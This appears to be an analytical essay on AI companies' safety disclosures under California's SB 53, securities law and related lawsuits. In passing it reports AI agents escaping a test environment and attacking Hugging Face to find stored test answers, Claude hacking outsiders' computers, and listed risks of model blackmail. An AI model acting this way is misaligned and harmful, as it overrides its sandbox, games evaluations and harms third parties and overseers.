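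Having two frameworks creates another ambiguity. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Calvin called the compliance framework weaker and complained that it had no binding provisions on models that only staff use. According to thezvi, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI has also had two documents since it added its Frontier Governance Framework in 2026.

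Amodei's defence is reasonable up to a point, because if every ambition in a voluntary policy became a legal duty, lawyers would advise the company to remove the ambitious parts. But when a spokesperson says "we follow our safety framework", listeners may assume this means the stricter of the two documents. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance covers the framework the law requires. A false statement about the voluntary policy could still break the law if it misled people about how the company manages catastrophic risk. California is also citing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in a suit under general consumer law, so a voluntary policy can have legal consequences. A public statement about compliance should always name the document and its version.

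### Anthropic's letter to Congress

Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that Claude's hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the letter better, though thezvi got the impression that Amodei also thinks a company making many decisions should expect some errors.

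The sentence gives a misconfiguration as the cause of both Claude's access to other people's computers and its attacks on them, but a misconfiguration can explain only the access. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents needed both a way out of the test environment and a reason to attack. According to KQED, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. Anthropic could have told Congress that a misconfiguration had given Claude access, and that it was still investigating why Claude had used that access to attack.

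Anyone checking the letter should have questioned the words "rather than", because they turned an explanation into a reassurance about the model's goals. That reassurance needed its own entry in the register and its own evidence. Someone who studies misalignment would have been the right person to read it.

### Risk in a share-offering document

A share prospectus lists whatever might hurt the business, usually without estimating how likely each problem is, while a risk report is supposed to include that estimate. The two can therefore sound very different even when the same company wrote both in good faith.

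The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a passage in Anthropic's S-1, added or kept in the November amendment, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm that a catastrophic AI incident could cause. In its August risk report, the company had rated several of the risks from its models "low". A disaster can be both unlikely and uninsurable, but an investor who read only the S-1 and a user who read only the rating would come away with opposite impressions. Anthropic should give both the likelihood and the severity whenever it mentions either.

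thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down the danger in its filing, mentioning existential risk only briefly and mostly treating alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. The listed risks do include blackmail by uncontrolled models, according to a Wall Street Journal passage that thezvi quotes. Anthropic can therefore describe many specific harms and still disclose little about the worst one, existential risk. This is one commentator's interpretation, and other readers might find the same language suitably sober for a financial document.

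The filing also contains facts that readers of a risk report need. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This matters to anyone relying on the Trust as a check on the executives. thezvi also says that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic treats the same process as a danger in its risk reports, and declared in the November amendment that it had met its threshold for that danger. A company can pursue something it considers dangerous, but readers should be able to find both facts in one place.

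In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, discovered that a software bug had exposed the data of people using its Google+ network, but told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a US federal appeals court allowed investors to sue, because warning that a problem could occur may mislead people if it already has. An AI company whose models have hacked outsiders should therefore check whether any problem its filing says could occur has already occurred.

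The other decision concerns opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. The court added that a company doesn't have to disclose every disagreement, such as one junior lawyer's doubts about the legality of a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. An AI developer might likewise not have to disclose a single tester's doubts, but leaving out a formal objection from the outside team it hired to check the claim would be much harder to justify.

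### Whether liability makes statements more accurate or vaguer

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because a company can't be sued for a false statement it never published. The good-faith exception only partly weakens this argument, since a company that relies on it may still have to defend itself in court. Securities law creates a similar incentive. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that a half-truth can violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, but silence alone doesn't.

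Being frank about risks can also help a developer's opponents in court. Days before California sued OpenAI over its reassurances, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, largely on the basis of the companies' own warnings. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Given both suits, a cautious lawyer might conclude that a developer should publish neither warnings nor reassurances.

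Telling developers to stop warning people about the danger would be poor advice. The nonprofits agree with the companies' warnings and use them to argue that the companies knew what they were doing. A developer that stopped warning people would still have internal records showing what it knew, and if a court ordered it to produce them, its silence would look worse than the warning.

Research on financial disclosure suggests that fear of lawsuits doesn't always produce vague language. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Nelson and Pritchard examined the risks that American companies describe to investors. While these descriptions were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. The gap narrowed after regulators made the descriptions compulsory, because the other companies improved. But part of the original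 difference may have come from a law that protected companies' forecasts if they included meaningful warnings, which gave companies a reason to be specific.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang, by contrast, found in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018) that lower legal risk led companies to disclose more. Some American states had made it harder, at different times, for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf, which allowed a comparison. Companies in those states then published more earnings forecasts and longer discussions of their results, though longer documents are not necessarily more accurate.

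Neither study was about AI safety. Investors can check an earnings forecast within months, but there may never be a clear test of a claim that catastrophic risk is low. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and developers' reporting has also changed because of public incidents and investor pressure, so the law's effect would be hard to isolate even with good data.

The findings suggest that companies become vague when the law punishes false statements but doesn't require specific ones. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. Google made no false statement in the meantime, but people using the model had no safety claims to check. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so a developer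 covered by the law can't avoid liability by waiting.

A required report can still be vague, so regulators should specify what it must contain, such as the model version, the safeguards in use and the outside evaluators' conclusions. They could also check whether the law is working by comparing each developer's system cards from before and after January 2026 and calculating what share of the safety claims include a number, a model version and a stated condition. If that share fell while the cards grew longer, that would suggest lawyers were replacing evidence with legally safer wording.
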